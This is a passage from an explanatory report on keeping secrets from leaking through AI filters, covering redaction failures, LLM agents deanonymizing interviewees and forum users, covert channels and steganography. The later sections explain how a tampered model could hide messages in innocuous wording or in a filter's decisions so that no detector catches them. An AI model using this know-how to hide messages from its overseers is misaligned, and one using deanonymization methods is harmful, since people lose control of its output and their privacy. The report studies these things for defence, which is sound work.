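|---|---|---|
| 999 (0.1%) | 59 | 49% |
| 9,990 (1%) | 10 | 9% |
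| 49,950 (5%) | about 1 | 2% |
| 99,900 (10%) | fewer than 1 | 1% |

An organisation that wants to cut its misses from ten to one must block about 40,000 more harmless items. A looser threshold greatly reduces the reviewers' work but allows 49 more leaks. No threshold is correct in general, because the choice depends on how much worse a leak is than a wrongly blocked item. That is a policy decision and can't be derived from the training data.

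Real filters are likely to do worse at cautious thresholds than the bell curves suggest. The State Department's model, for example, had an extremely cautious release threshold of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet 13 per cent of the exempt cables scored at or below it. Lowering the threshold further would have caught some of them, but only by sending many more cables to reviewers. A small change in the threshold will not help if a page contains no sign of the secret that the filter can recognise.

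Two thresholds are still better than one when people are available to review the middle group, because reviewers can concentrate on doubtful items. The reviewers' workload was considerable even for the cables, since 36 per cent of those from 1997 needed a full human decision.

### How often do human reviewers disagree?

A filter that misses 1 per cent of restricted items might still be an improvement if human reviewers miss 5 per cent. There is little evidence on how often reviewers make such mistakes. In 2016, Souza and colleagues had not seen any controlled experiment on how far officials agree about what should be secret, even though the United States had spent over $16 billion on protecting classified information the previous year.

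The nearest thing found to a human error rate for recognising classified information comes from the dispute over Hillary Clinton's private email server. Reviewers later decided that 6.9 per cent of the emails they examined contained classified information, which Clinton and her aides had not treated as such. This figure measures disagreement between two groups of experienced people. It isn't an error rate, because the later reviewers may have been wrong about some of the emails. The review also left out the messages that Clinton and her aides had correctly kept on secure systems, so it can't show what share of secrets they recognised.

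Even a proper experiment would need more than a simple agreement rate. If two reviewers each picked 3.47 per cent of the cables at random and called them exempt, they would agree on 93 per cent of all cables by chance. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the 1997 cables on which the State Department's model made a decision, *pₒ* is 0.990 and *pₑ* is 0.961, which gives a κ of about 0.73. This is a good result, though less impressive than 99 per cent. It also leaves out the difficult cables in the middle group.

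Interpreting the 0.73 requires the κ of two reviewers who judged the same cables independently. The model would be a poor substitute for a second reviewer if their κ were 0.9, but it would agree with the first reviewer more than a colleague does if their κ were 0.6. Federal News Network reported Stein's claim that the model was 97 per cent as accurate as humans, but the test used human decisions as the answer key, so it could not measure how accurate the humans were. Souza and colleagues asked for double-blind tests of reviewers for this reason.

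### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The US Department of Defense has decided to try automating classification, partly because it thinks the present human system works badly. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools from the Air Force. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the Air Force had complained in an earlier notice of high error rates and frequent overclassification under the manual process. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* gives a deadline of 180 days for a limited first version. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, in which an official first determines that information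 is secret. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) covered the rollout in late November.

It is unclear whether ACME uses a learned classifier. The memo describes it as a suite of "artificial intelligence-aided tools", which could mean a model trained on past decisions, a language model that looks up written guidance, or both. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's question about which AI models it would use.

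ACME was announced as a system for classifying information, which is different from approving its release. But if it wrongly marks a secret document unclassified, a guard may release that document, so the difference may matter less than it appears to. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human mislabelling but might also spread misclassification faster. He also worried that adversaries could piece together sensitive information from many separately declassified items.

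### Models that choose what another model may see

The filters described so far all examine a finished document. In 2024, two research groups placed the filter earlier, using a trusted model to decide what a less trusted one receives.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) studied personal assistants that deal with outside companies. An assistant that books a restaurant table needs the user's name and phone number, and perhaps a food allergy, but not the rest of the user's medical history. An ordinary assistant has all the user's data in its input and must decide what to share during the conversation. An outsider could mislead it about the purpose of the conversation. For an assistant based on Google's Gemini Ultra, one such message reduced the share of private data that it protected from 94 to 45 per cent.

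AirGapAgent uses two models. The first selects the data that the user's task requires. The second talks to the outsider and has access only to that data. The user sets the task before the conversation begins, so nothing the outsider says can affect the selection. The assistant protected 97 per cent of the private data under the same attack. The design resembles robust declassification, in which an active attacker should learn no more than a passive one. Most of the remaining errors come from the first model misjudging what a task needs.

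The tests used invented people, whose data came in neat pairs such as "dietary restriction: peanuts", and each conversation was one question and one answer. Real assistants can open mailboxes and search files. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of assistants that browse the web, found that telling them to use only necessary data reduced disclosure only partly and made them less successful at their tasks. An assistant that lacks information may get it from a source it was not supposed to use, so selecting the right data for the second model is not enough if that model can reach the rest itself.

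PAPILLON uses a rewriter for a similar purpose. Its user has a small trusted model on a local computer and wants help from a stronger model run by an outside company. The local model writes a new request without the private details, sends it out, and combines the reply with the original request to produce the final answer. For example, one user wanted to paraphrase a message about a named customer's clothes being ready for delivery. The local model sent the outside model a request to paraphrase a message about a customer's clothes, leaving out the name.

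Li and colleagues tested this on 237 real requests to chatbots. When the best local model rewrote the requests, the final answer was at least as good as the chatbot's original one in 85.5 per cent of cases, and 7.5 per cent of the private details reached the outside model. Deleting the details leaked none by their measure, but only 77.2 per cent of answers were as good as the original, compared with 88.2 per cent when the outside model received the full request. Rewriting therefore avoided most of the loss in quality caused by deletion. The requests contained about three private details each, so if no request leaked more than one, more than one request in five leaked something.

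Leakage depended heavily on the choice of local model. A larger one, Mistral-Small, produced answers of almost the same quality but leaked 27.4 per cent of the details. It removed people's names more reliably than nationalities or company names. Some rewritten requests also no longer matched what the user wanted. In one case, a request to rewrite an email became a question about cheap transport.

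Another language model scored the rewritten requests for leakage. When Li and colleagues checked a sample of 50, the majority of their human judges agreed with the model's scores 86 per cent of the time. In most disagreements, the model had counted a leak that the judges did not see, so the true leakage may be somewhat lower than 7.5 per cent. But the researchers had chosen requests with explicit details, such as names and employers, because these are easy to list and count. The remark about the berth contains no such detail, so a filter could score perfectly on this kind of test and still release it.

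## What can still be learned from sanitised data?

A *sanitiser* removes or rewrites sensitive content so that the rest of an item can leave the restricted side. The taggers and rewriters of the previous section are sanitisers, and so is an official who blacks out text by hand. A sanitised page can still reveal a secret in four ways. The sensitive words may be hidden but still in the file. They may be gone but have left a gap whose size shows what they were. The remaining facts may identify the person or operation anyway. Or several pages may together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

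Hidden words and telltale gaps are file format problems, and engineers know how to fix most of them. The other two failures are much harder to prevent because they depend on what the text means and on what else its readers know.

### Covered text that is still in the file

On 19 December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told Congress that it was releasing hundreds of thousands of pages of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as required by a law signed a month earlier. Some of the files still contained text that had been blacked out. A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions, so one instruction can print a sentence and a later one can draw a black rectangle over it. A reader sees only the rectangle, but the sentence is still in the file.

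Cohen of CNN traced one of these passages to a lawsuit that lawyers for the US Virgin Islands had amended in February 2021. The faulty document became an exhibit in a related case in March 2022, and the Justice Department, which hadn't made the original mistake, later posted that case's entire docket without catching it. A learned filter could miss it too if it worked from an image of the page, but it would at least have the words to classify if it read the text stored in the file.

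According to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the redaction errors that victims and their lawyers had reported amounted to about 0.001 per cent of the material. That would be ten pages in a million, though the harm depends on whose names are on them.

People often redact documents by covering text without deleting it. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched an archive of about ten million US court documents and found 6,541 names redacted this way. They also tested 11 popular redaction tools, and two of them left the full text in the file.

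### Gaps that show what was removed

The other nine tools deleted the text but still leaked information about it. In most fonts, letters have different widths, so the gap left by a deleted word shows how wide the word was. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, but "cat" is too narrow to fill the gap left by any of them. Someone with a list of possible names can cross out any that don't fit. Files saved from Microsoft Word can reveal more, because Word slightly adjusts the positions of letters along a line, and the adjustments after a gap can depend on the deleted letters.

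Bland and colleagues measured the leak in bits, using a list of 151,671 American surnames. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a leak of *b* bits reduces *N* equally likely names to about *N*/2^*b*. For a name in Times New Roman, in a file from an older version of Word, the layout leaked 12.4 bits on average, which leaves about 28 names. A guesser who also knew how common each surname was would pick the right one 59 per cent of the time, or 81 per cent if the font was Calibri. In Courier every letter has the same width, so the gap shows only the number of letters, which leaks about 3 bits.

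These figures come from simulated redactions of newspaper articles, in which the missing name was always on the list. Redactions in real documents were harder to reverse. Bland and colleagues examined 769 vulnerable redactions of names in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and in reports by government inspectors. More than half matched nothing on a list of seven million names, and only three matched exactly one name. But a reader who knows that the name belongs to one of thirty officials has far fewer names to check. In an archive of declassified national security documents, where the missing words were mostly countries and nationalities, five of the nine vulnerable redactions had a single match.

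The US National Security Agency advises staff to replace the sensitive words in the original document with meaningless ones before creating the PDF, which prevents this leak. Converting the page to an image helps less. In a small test by Bland and colleagues, it reduced the leak from about 11 bits to 8. An AI system that writes plain text has no such layout to leak, although a sanitiser that replaced each letter with an asterisk would still reveal the length of each removed word.

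### Facts that identify a person

A document with no names in it can still identify one person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's classic finding that the combination of postcode, date of birth and sex is unique for 87 per cent of Americans. An official can delete those three columns from a table, but prose has no columns to delete. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued that nobody can write a specification for removing private information from free text, because whether a phrase is private depends on context that the text may not include.

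*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reader can recover from sanitised versions of patient descriptions in medical exam questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model split each original text into single facts. The imagined attacker knew three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded, much as an acquaintance might know about somebody's hobbies and recent job loss. A search program used the three facts to find the best-matching sanitised record. A language model then compared that record with the original, fact by fact, and gave a privacy score between 0 (reveals everything) and 1 (reveals nothing).

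Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal identifiers scored 0.26 on the medical texts. Xin and colleagues interpreted this as meaning that 74 per cent of the information was still available, though the figure is approximate because a partly revealed fact counts as half. Unsanitised texts scored 0.15, so the tool raised the score by only 0.11. It removed the names, addresses and dates it was built to find but left the medical and social history, which the attacker used.

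The study also shows how an organisation could misjudge the privacy of its data. A cruder measure, which counts overlapping words, gave the tool's output a privacy score of 0.73 and the originals 0.71. Anyone who relied on it would have thought the texts fairly safe before they were sanitised.

### The Anthropic interviews

A real release soon provided a test. On 4 December 2025, after redacting some details, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked people how they use AI at work. In 125 of them, scientists described a recent research project from the first idea to the final result.

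Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to look for the projects in published work. Of the 125 transcripts, 24 mentioned a publication, and for six of those Li found the specific paper or thesis. A thesis has one author, so it identifies the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than half a dollar. Most of these people could be identified only from a combination of details. The AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out one detail after another until together they fitted a single project.

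Some of the scientists had admitted doubts about their own skills or criticised colleagues, so exposure could hurt them. Li notified Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for another group of interviewees promised that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them.

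Later studies found more people. Lermen and colleagues ran their own system on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly. It gave no answer for the other 22. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's approach to all 1,250 transcripts and kept 53 (4 per cent) with verifiable evidence of who the speaker was or of a small group that included the speaker. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), a first pass over the same transcripts produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them (9.9 per cent), but nobody had yet verified these candidates.

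These rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and different standards of proof. None of the researchers had a list of the actual participants to check their identifications against. Most interviewees remained unidentified in every study, but an organisation that promised 1,250 people anonymity would not consider its sanitiser successful if 53 of them were identified.

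### Searching on a large scale

Lermen and colleagues also ran tests in which they knew the right answers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their real names. A language model removed the names, links and usernames but kept details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users (67 per cent) and named the wrong person for 25.

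In a larger test, language models searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of the proposed matches were right, the models found 45 per cent of the people. An older technique that compares lists of attributes found 0.1 per cent.

People who had written more were much easier to identify. When the only evidence was what people said about films in different Reddit communities, the models identified 2.8 per cent of users at the same threshold. At a looser threshold, where 90 per cent of matches were right, they identified 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The Hacker News results probably overstate the risk to somebody who is trying to hide, because people who link their forum account to their career page are careless about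 anonymity, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge.

It might seem safer if the attacker doesn't know whether the target is in the data at all. Lermen and colleagues have a formula for this. Let π be the share of targets who really have a match. For those targets, let *T* be the rate of correct matches and *F* the rate of wrong ones. For targets without a match, let *G* be the rate at which the attacker proposes one anyway. The share of proposed matches that are right is then

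precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*G*).

Suppose that 1 in 100 targets has a match, *T* is 0.5 and *F* is 0.02. If *G* is 0.01, only a third of the proposed matches are right, and the attacker can't do much with them. If *G* is 0.001, 81 per cent are right. Uncertainty about who is in the data protects people mainly from attackers who guess too readily. In a test on split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimated that language models could still find about 9 per cent of the matchable users at 90 per cent precision when only 1 in 10,000 targets had a match.

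### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

One reply is that deleting names is a poor way to sanitise text, and that a language model can do better if its rewriting is tested against an adversary. In a method that Xin and colleagues tested, a model tries to infer personal attributes from the text, then rewrites the text to defeat its own inferences, and runs this cycle three times. The table compares this method with simpler ones. "Matched" is the share of sanitised records that the search program correctly linked to their originals from three known facts. The last column measures how useful the text still was, by how often a model answered the exam question correctly from the sanitised patient description.

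| Method | Privacy score, medical | Privacy score, chats | Matched, medical | Matched, chats | Exam answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 92% | 97% | 69% |
| Remove identifiers (Microsoft) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Rewrite and paraphrase | 0.33 | 0.38 | 70% | 74% | 67% |
| Detect and generalise phrases | 0.55 | 0.29 | 55% | 82% | 62% |
| Rewrite against simulated attacker | 0.53 | 0.46 | 54% | 65% | 62% |

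The reply is right about the direction. Rewriting against an attacker scored roughly twice as high on privacy as the commercial tool on the medical texts, and it did best of these methods on the chats. The loss of useful information was moderate. The model answered 44 per cent of the exam questions correctly with no patient description. The original descriptions added 25 percentage points, and rewriting them lost seven of those points.

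But the search program still found the right record more than half the time, and about half the information remained. One reason is that the rewriting hid what the simulated attacker looked for, which was only eight attributes: age, sex, education, income, occupation, location, place of birth and relationship status. When the real attacker knew the first three facts in a medical record, which usually include age and sex, the program matched 39 per cent of the rewritten records. When the attacker knew the last three, which tend to be details such as laboratory results, it matched 64 per cent.

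On the restricted side, an organisation could ask the simulated attacker a different question, such as whether the page suggests that anybody is watching the harbour. That might well catch the remark about the empty berth, but it works only for secrets that somebody has thought to list, and the list would be highly sensitive.

The simulated attacker should also be at least as capable as the real one. A model that can read only the text is a weak substitute for an agent that can search the web. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* uses a more realistic test, in which sanitisers rewrite the 53 identifiable interviews and agents with web access then try to identify the speakers again. Even if these agents fail, others might succeed, including more capable ones built after the text is released.

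Xin and colleagues also tried replacing the records with artificial ones generated by a model trained on the originals. On the chats this raised the privacy score to 0.83, but the mix of topics matched the real one less closely. On the medical texts it scored 0.52, no better than rewriting. Adding differential privacy, the guarantee that Gehani and Ciocarlie wanted for military filters, raised the medical score to 0.90 even with a very loose setting. But the artificial patient descriptions were so garbled that the share of correct exam answers fell to 42 per cent, slightly below the result with no description.

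### Releasing only groups

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by releasing no individual text. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024 to study how people use the company's chatbot, works this way. A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that are too small, and a model audits the remaining descriptions and removes any that might identify somebody. Analysts see, for example, that many people asked for help with shipping schedules, but they don't see the conversations.

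Each step can remove private details that the earlier ones missed. If a summary includes a patient's name, the name is unlikely to appear in the description of a group of several hundred, and the auditor has a chance to catch it if it does. If the interviews had been grouped in this way, a description such as "scientists using AI to analyse data" would have given Li nothing to search for.

The models that write the summaries and audit the descriptions may overlook the same things, which would make the audit less useful than it seems. Dropping small groups resembles *k-anonymity*, an older rule that every person in a dataset must look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Lermen and colleagues note that this rule was designed for databases with explicit identifiers, and it is less clear what it means for conversations to look the same. A group's size also offers little protection if one person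 can contribute many of its conversations.

A more basic problem for a classified network is that a minimum group size protects facts about individuals, which are rare, but not secrets that many people share. If 200 analysts ask about night-time traffic at one harbour, their questions easily pass the size test, and the receiving side can learn from the group's title which harbour somebody is watching. An auditor that looks for personal information would find nothing to flag.

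### Secrets that no single item contains

Suppose an employer releases the average salary of a team of ten, which is 50,000. A month later one person leaves, and the employer releases the average for the remaining nine, which is 48,000. Neither average alone reveals anybody's pay, but a reader who has both can subtract the nine's total of 432,000 from the ten's total of 500,000 and learn that the person who left earned 68,000.

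A filter that classifies one item at a time can't prevent this, however accurate it is, because it processes the second average without the first. If the second average would be harmless alone, the filter must either release it, which reveals the salary to anyone who has the first, or block it every time, even when there is no first average. More training data won't help, because the filter would need information about what the organisation has already released, which isn't in the item.

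In the Epstein files, Associated Press reporters repeatedly found a name redacted in one document but visible in another version of the same file, according to The Standard. Even a perfect redaction fails if readers can find the missing word elsewhere. Large releases contain many duplicates and near-duplicates, and reviewers who see one document at a time cannot keep their decisions consistent.

AI assistants that remember earlier conversations create subtler cases. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases, each spread over several sessions. In one case, a session explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. Other sessions connect the user to that schedule through a series of references and give a date. Later the user asks for a short message to a letting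 office about a change of payment date. The message doesn't need to mention the arrears, but an assistant that has connected these details may mention them.

To check that the secret depended on combining sessions, the researchers required three language models to reject it when they saw any session alone, and at least two to find it in the full history. Even a flawless filter would therefore have passed every session.

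An assistant based on a fairly small model stated the complete secret in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, compared with 22.9 per cent when it had the full history and never when it had no history. The memory systems revealed the secret less often than the full history partly because they lost or failed to retrieve some of the facts, which is not really a privacy feature. The cases were synthetic and language models graded the answers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens to real users.

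Yang and colleagues then tried several defences. Masking personal values in the stored records eliminated the leaks in the two memory systems they examined most closely, but in one of them it also cut the share of completed tasks from 20 to 5 per cent. An instruction to respect privacy hardly helped in that system and roughly halved the leaks in the other.

The most informative defence left the facts in place but removed the connections between them, by replacing names and identifiers shared by several records with a different label each time. In 207 cases that Yang and colleagues examined, the service, place and date all remained visible, yet disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 per cent in one system and from 15.0 to 1.9 per cent in the other. A sanitiser that checks only whether sensitive values appear would have given the same result before and after the replacement.

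A filter on the assistant's final answer worked best. It removed the leaks completely in one system and almost completely in the other, without reducing the share of completed tasks. The filter could catch the whole secret because the assistant had already joined the facts in its answer, and because the filter had information about what the task permitted the assistant to share. The result therefore doesn't contradict the claim about filters that check one item at a time. If the assistant had sent the same facts to the letting office in four separate messages, each message could have passed the filter, and the office could have joined the facts itself.

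One remedy is for the filter to keep a record of what it has already released. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe a system that controls what AI agents share with one another. In their example, an agent arranges meetings for a user. Deleting the word "medical" from the user's calendar may not hide the reason for the appointments, because their pattern can reveal it, so the agent should send only one suitable time. A version of the system also tracks earlier disclosures and blocks a new one if the estimated total risk would exceed a limit, though it is difficult to set a limit that can be trusted.

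Such a record must cover everything the recipients could combine. If two departments release data through separate filters, neither filter's history is complete. A joint history would solve that, but it would also be a single list of everything the organisation has disclosed and how risky each disclosure was, which would be valuable to an adversary. No history can include what other people publish later. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's dataset described work that was unfinished or under review. Their interviews may be anonymous now, but Li warns that they could become identifiable when the papers come out.

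## Can information be hidden in data that looks harmless?

Most of the leaks described so far were accidents, in which a sanitiser missed something or a reader combined facts that nobody expected to be combined. A disloyal analyst or a tampered model can also deliberately hide a secret in a page, in a form that neither a reviewer nor a filter will detect.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot send the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, which the customer can examine, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

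Blocking a program's files and messages does not stop it from leaking data. The program's owner has to receive a bill, for instance, and the program could encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a restricted format for bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Many computers also stop a program from opening a file that another program is using, so a program that can only read files can still send a signal by opening a file that the owner then checks to see whether it is busy. The program can also send a message through its effect on the machine's speed. Other activity makes that signal noisy, but as long as the effect is not zero, codes from information theory can get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

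Lampson sorted these routes into storage that one program can write and another can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were never intended to carry information. The harbour summary is a legitimate channel because the boundary is supposed to let it through. The danger is that the way it is written could carry a second message.

Lampson's remedy, *masking*, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into these channels. The customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the program's owner could refuse the job. To control the program's effect on the machine's speed, the operating system would have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk operations until its behaviour matched the customer's specification. Lampson expected this to take a lot of computing resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, a less demanding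 alternative he mentioned is to limit how many bits the channel can carry.

### How slow is slow enough?

The US government took the cheaper option in the Orange Book, its criteria for judging whether computers were secure enough for classified work. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the criteria first appeared in August 1983 and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* uses "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did. In a *storage channel*, one program directly or indirectly writes something that another can read, as with the busy file. In a *timing channel*, one program changes its use of the machine in a way that another can detect from response times.

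The guideline gives three rates. The last column shows how long a channel at each rate would take to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

| Rate | Guidance | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | Anything faster is "high" | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit a second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 4 minutes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Systems should be able to audit anything faster, where possible | 43 minutes |

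The first figure was about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal displayed it.

The officials did not demand zero leakage because some slow channels result from how computers work. Programs share a processor, a memory and a disk, so each can affect how quickly the others run. Removing this effect completely would slow the machine for every legitimate user. Auditing is much less of a burden, and it gives administrators a chance to notice a serious leak and deal with it.

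This was a reasonable compromise for documents. At one bit a second, a page of 3,000 characters takes almost seven hours to leak. But the key takes about four minutes, and the yes-or-no answer to "is anybody watching the berth?" takes one second. A rate slow enough to protect a large collection of reports may not protect a small secret. The guideline also doesn't limit the total leaked over a year. Such a limit requires a way to add up leaks. One option is min-entropy accounting, which measures how much the releases improve an attacker's chance of guessing the secret on the first attempt.

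### A device that limits a timing channel

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a device designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory for one important timing channel. The channel arises when messages travel from the receiving side to the restricted side. The messages carry no secrets, but the sender needs an acknowledgement that each one arrived, and a tampered program on the restricted side can leak information by choosing when to acknowledge.

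Suppose that the program can reply after a time *θ*, which means 0, or after 2*θ*, which means 1. Let *N*(*k*) be the number of different signals that fit into a total time *k*. Every signal ends with one of the two replies, so

*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − *θ*) + *N*(*k* − 2*θ*).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, so *N* grows by a factor of about 1.618 in each period *θ*. The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or 0.69 bits per period. The capacity approaches one bit per period as the number of delays the program can choose from increases.

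The Pump sits between the two sides and stores messages in a buffer. It acknowledges each message once it is stored, so the restricted program can affect the timing directly only when the buffer is full. To keep the buffer from filling, the Pump delays its acknowledgements by random amounts, chosen so that the sender's average wait matches the restricted side's recent average. A program that slows down to send a signal changes that average only a little. The random delays have no maximum, because otherwise the program could wait longer than the maximum and send a signal free of noise.

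If *O* is the shortest possible time for an acknowledgement and the buffer holds *n* messages, the worst-case capacity falls from 1/*O* to 1/(*nO*). With an *O* of one millisecond and a buffer of 1,000 messages, that is a drop from 1,000 bits a second to one. Honest users are barely slowed, because on average they wait about as long as the restricted side would have made them wait anyway. The worst-case figure is less certain than it looks, because Kang and Moskowitz examined three ways of sending signals through the Pump but gave only an informal argument for one of them, leaving the full analysis for later.

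The Pump does not handle downgrading, so it could not be used to release the harbour summary. But it does show how to limit a leak without having to decide whether a particular delay carries hidden information.

### Eight ways to say that the road is good

*Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message inside data that looks ordinary. Unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable to outsiders, it conceals that there is a message at all. In the standard illustration, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons gave in the 1980s, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will stop the correspondence if anything looks suspicious. They must hide the plan in letters about something else. In the harbour case, the filter is the warden, and the prisoners are a tampered model on the restricted side and an accomplice on the receiving side.

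Suppose the model has eight equally good ways to say that road access is good. Its choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If every sentence offers such a choice, 86 sentences can carry a 256-bit key. At twenty sentences a page, they fit in five one-page harbour summaries. Seventeen sentences can carry 51 bits, which is enough to identify any square metre of the Earth's surface. Every sentence may be true, harmless and about cranes and roads, so a filter that checks for sensitive content would have no reason to block any of them.

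The capacity is lower if the wordings are not equally common. Suppose an honest model uses one of the eight half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen. A tampered model that used all eight equally often would stand out over many summaries. If it matched the honest model's proportions, it could hide at most 2.4 bits per sentence on average, and the key would need about 107 sentences.

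The filter's decisions can also leak information. If someone on the receiving side can see whether the filter allowed or blocked an item, each decision can carry one bit, because a person on the restricted side can choose to submit something that will pass or something that won't. A 256-bit key can leak through 256 visible decisions, even if every item that passed was identical. Detailed error messages let each decision carry more. A filter that either releases an item or gives one of fifteen reasons for blocking it has sixteen possible responses, which can carry four bits.

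### When no detector can work

A carelessly hidden message is often detectable. The eight wordings might appear in the wrong proportions, or the sentences might sound slightly odd, and a classifier trained on enough examples could learn to spot these flaws. Whether a detector can succeed depends on how much the altered texts, as a group, differ from ordinary ones.

Christian Cachin made this precise in 1998. Let *C*(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary text is *x*, and *S*(*x*) the probability that a text with a hidden message is *x*. The difference between the two distributions is

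D(*C*, *S*) = Σₓ *C*(*x*) log₂ (*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)).

The hiding method is ε-secure if this number is below ε. It is perfectly secure if the number is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. Wang and Moulin observe in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can reliably detect the message in that case.

If the difference ε is above zero, the definition implies that a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a share 2^(−ε) of the altered texts, which is 93 per cent when ε is 0.1. But the differences add up over independent texts. For a hundred texts the total may reach 10, and a detector that examines them together is then guaranteed to miss only 0.1 per cent of altered sets. A filter that keeps past releases and examines them together might therefore find a pattern that it can't find in any single page, unless the difference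 is exactly zero.

For years, researchers could reduce the difference to exactly zero only for special kinds of data, such as uniformly random noise. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that this can be done for any kind of data whose distribution the sender knows. They tested their method on text from the language model GPT-2 and on the output of speech and image models. The measured difference was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods usually produced differences many orders of magnitude larger.

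This result applies to human reviewers and to every detector that examines only the text, however large the detector is and however many examples its developers collect, because there is no difference to learn. The filter in the earlier example caught 990 of 1,000 restricted items and blocked 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If the 1,000 items had instead been otherwise harmless text containing perfectly hidden messages, the filter would have blocked about 1 per cent of them too, catching about 10 and releasing about 990. Changing the threshold would not help, because the filter would still block both kinds of text at about the same rate.

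The proof assumes, among other things, that the sender knows the exact distribution of ordinary data. Nobody can write down the distribution of human letters, which also changes with the news and the season. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The assumption is much easier to satisfy for AI output. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so anyone who controls the software that picks the words has the distribution. The result does not show that a language model could hide messages this well by itself, without control of that software.

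The sender and receiver must also share a secret key in advance. An outsider who tampers with a model before it enters the restricted environment could arrange this, but a model that acquired unwanted aims in training may have no receiver to share a key with.

The last assumption is that the text arrives unaltered. The warden in this theory reads the letters but never changes them, whereas an organisation that controls the boundary can edit text before releasing it. It can also look for evidence outside the text. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* gives the example of finding a steganography app on somebody's phone. On a classified network, the equivalent is to inspect the software that runs the model, which may reveal more than reading the model's summaries.

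### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Information can also pass through harmless-looking data when nobody has designed a code. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. The researchers then trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student was never given the instruction, but it often acquired the preference.

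The size of the effect can depend heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 replies from a teacher that was told to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when training could change all of its weights, and 87 per cent of the time when training could change only a very small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA).

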